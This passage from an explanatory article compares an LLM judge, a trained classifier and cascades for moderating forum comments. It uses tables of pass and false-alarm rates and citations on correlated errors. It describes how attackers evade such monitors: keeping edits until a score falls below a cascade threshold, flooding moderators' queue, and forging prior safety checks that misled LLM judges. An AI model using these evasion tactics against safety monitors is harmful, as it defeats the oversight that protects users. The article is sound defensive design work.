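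Real systems often make mistakes on the same comments. Suppose the judge misses 60% of the abusive comments that the classifier misses, and wrongly flags 60% of the harmless ones that the classifier wrongly flags.

| Design | Abuse passed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the judge | 28% | 4% |
| Replace it with the classifier | 19% | 5% |
| Flag if either does, independent errors | 5.3% | 8.8% |
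| Flag if either does, correlated errors | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| Flag only if both do, independent errors | 41.7% | 0.2% |
| Flag only if both do, correlated errors | 35.6% | 3.0% |

Correlation more than doubles the pass rate of the "either" design. If the judge missed every comment that the classifier missed, the pass rate would be 19% and adding the judge would catch no additional abuse. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives a similar calculation for two stages that must both agree, and warns that two prompts to the same model may act as a single detector.

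The "either" design also gains part of its advantage by raising more false alarms. If errors are independent, the operator would have to raise the classifier's threshold until it wrongly flagged only about 1% of harmless comments to bring the design's false-alarm rate down to 5%. The classifier would then catch less abuse, so the operator has to measure the pass rate again before comparing the designs.

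Different kinds of judge seem to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared typed decision models with LLM judges on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. On 84 of the most confident errors made by Jev, a typed decision model, three LLM judges repeated the wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, another typed decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

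Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers, because the human raters often disagreed too. The study also didn't test fine-tuned encoders or deliberate attacks. But it gives the operator a good reason to measure the overlap instead of multiplying the two pass rates.

Attacks could make the overlap smaller or larger. A misspelling that gets a comment past the classifier may not affect the judge, and a command that gets a comment past the judge may make the classifier more likely to flag it. But an adaptive attacker will look for a single comment that passes both. A pass rate for the combined design is therefore reliable only if it is measured by attacking the two systems together.

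### Sending only uncertain comments to the judge

Running the judge on every comment gives up the classifier's savings. In a cascade, the classifier labels the clear cases and sends only uncertain ones to the judge.

Suppose the classifier publishes comments with a probability of abuse below 0.2, flags those above 0.8 and sends the rest to the judge. The judge now receives harder comments than before, so its error rates should be measured on those. In the invented figures below, the judge passes 40% of the abusive comments it receives and flags 15% of the harmless ones.

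| | Published by the classifier | Sent to the judge | Flagged by the classifier | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments, under attack | 10% | 20% | 70% | 10% + 8% = 18% passed |
| Harmless comments | 90% | 8% | 2% | 2% + 1.2% = 3.2% flagged |

On a day with 100 abusive and 9,900 harmless comments, the judge would review 812 of them instead of 10,000. But even a perfect judge couldn't reduce the pass rate below 10%, because it never receives the comments that the classifier confidently publishes. An attacker who knows this will keep editing until the probability falls below 0.2, instead of stopping at 0.5.

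Published results for cascades vary. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind's cascade of probes and an LLM missed fewer harmful texts than the LLM alone, and used the LLM less than 10% of the time. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, cascades that started with Jev and passed uncertain cases to cheaper LLMs were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, and choosing the thresholds on the test data made that gain look larger. The main benefit was lower cost, since a cascade matched the best LLM judge for less than half its price on seven of nine datasets.

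Training may explain part of the difference. Google's probes were trained for their task, whereas Jev, like the LLM judges, had only the written criteria. A classifier trained on the forum's labels may therefore complement a judge better than Jev did, but neither study tested this.

The cascade also depends on the classifier's confidence being meaningful. Roitman describes a cascade whose first judge was close to guessing. Even after the researchers corrected that judge's overconfidence, the cascade sent 92.3% to 100% of items to the stronger judge, so it saved almost nothing.

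The width of the uncertain range also matters. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a detector with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 on either side sends on texts that score between 0.10 and 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 sends on everything from 0 to 0.30, including many clearly harmless texts.

*When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) points out that a cascade gives attackers more decisions to influence, either to cause errors or to raise costs. The forum's operator should measure both how much abuse gets through and how many harmless comments an attacker can push into the uncertain range.

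The first stage can instead be a deliberately oversensitive filter. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that select content in areas such as biology and self-harm for a reasoning model to review. Content the classifiers don't select is published without that review, so this design lets through at least as much abuse as the reasoning model would alone. It is meant to reduce expensive reviews and false alarms.

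### Choosing for the forum

The forum should keep its judge if the rules change often, the operator has few reliable labels, or the classifier's pass rate isn't clearly lower at the same false-alarm rate. It should replace the judge if the rules are stable, there are many labels and the classifier does better in the full test. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its model, which reasons from a written policy. Using both the judge and the classifier makes sense if they miss different comments and the moderators can handle the extra flags.

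Before switching, the operator can run the classifier alongside the judge for a few weeks without acting on the classifier's verdicts. People should label the comments on which the two disagree and some that both would publish, because labelling only flagged comments would leave out the abuse that both systems miss.

Finding the abuse that a classifier misses takes many labels. If 19 of 100 abusive comments get past the classifier on a day with 9,900 harmless ones, a random sample of 500 comments that it would publish will contain about one abusive comment. Sampling more heavily from comments with middling scores finds more, but the operator then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the pass rate. Some of the sample should still be random, because this method won't find attacks that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

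### What a verdict can trigger

Every design in the comparison still makes mistakes, so the operator should limit what a mistake can do. The software can hide a flagged comment until a moderator looks at it, but a flag shouldn't trigger an account deletion or a police report. The software can also publish a comment classified as "harmless" without exempting its author from later checks. Separate review and support routes, like those in Li and colleagues' test, let the software respond differently to an uncertain verdict and to a person who may need help.

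Restricting these actions reduces the damage term in Manadhata and Wing's ratio. In the invented figures at the start, changing the wording scored 12 ÷ 6 = 2 against the judge. If user reports let moderators remove the comment quickly and the damage falls to 3 points, the score falls to 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The attack is no harder, but attackers have less incentive to try it.

If the forum uses earlier verdicts, its software should also read them from a database, never from text that a user can write. Forged safety checks misled Jev and the LLM judges on phishing emails.

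The operator also needs to protect moderators' time. On an ordinary day, the system described at the start flags 575 comments. If moderators can review 600 a day, an attacker can fill the queue by getting 25 harmless comments flagged. The operator can limit how many places in the queue one account takes up and move comments that many people will see to the front. A comment that exceeds an account's limit should stay hidden until a moderator has time to review it, because publishing it automatically would reward the attacker for filling the queue.
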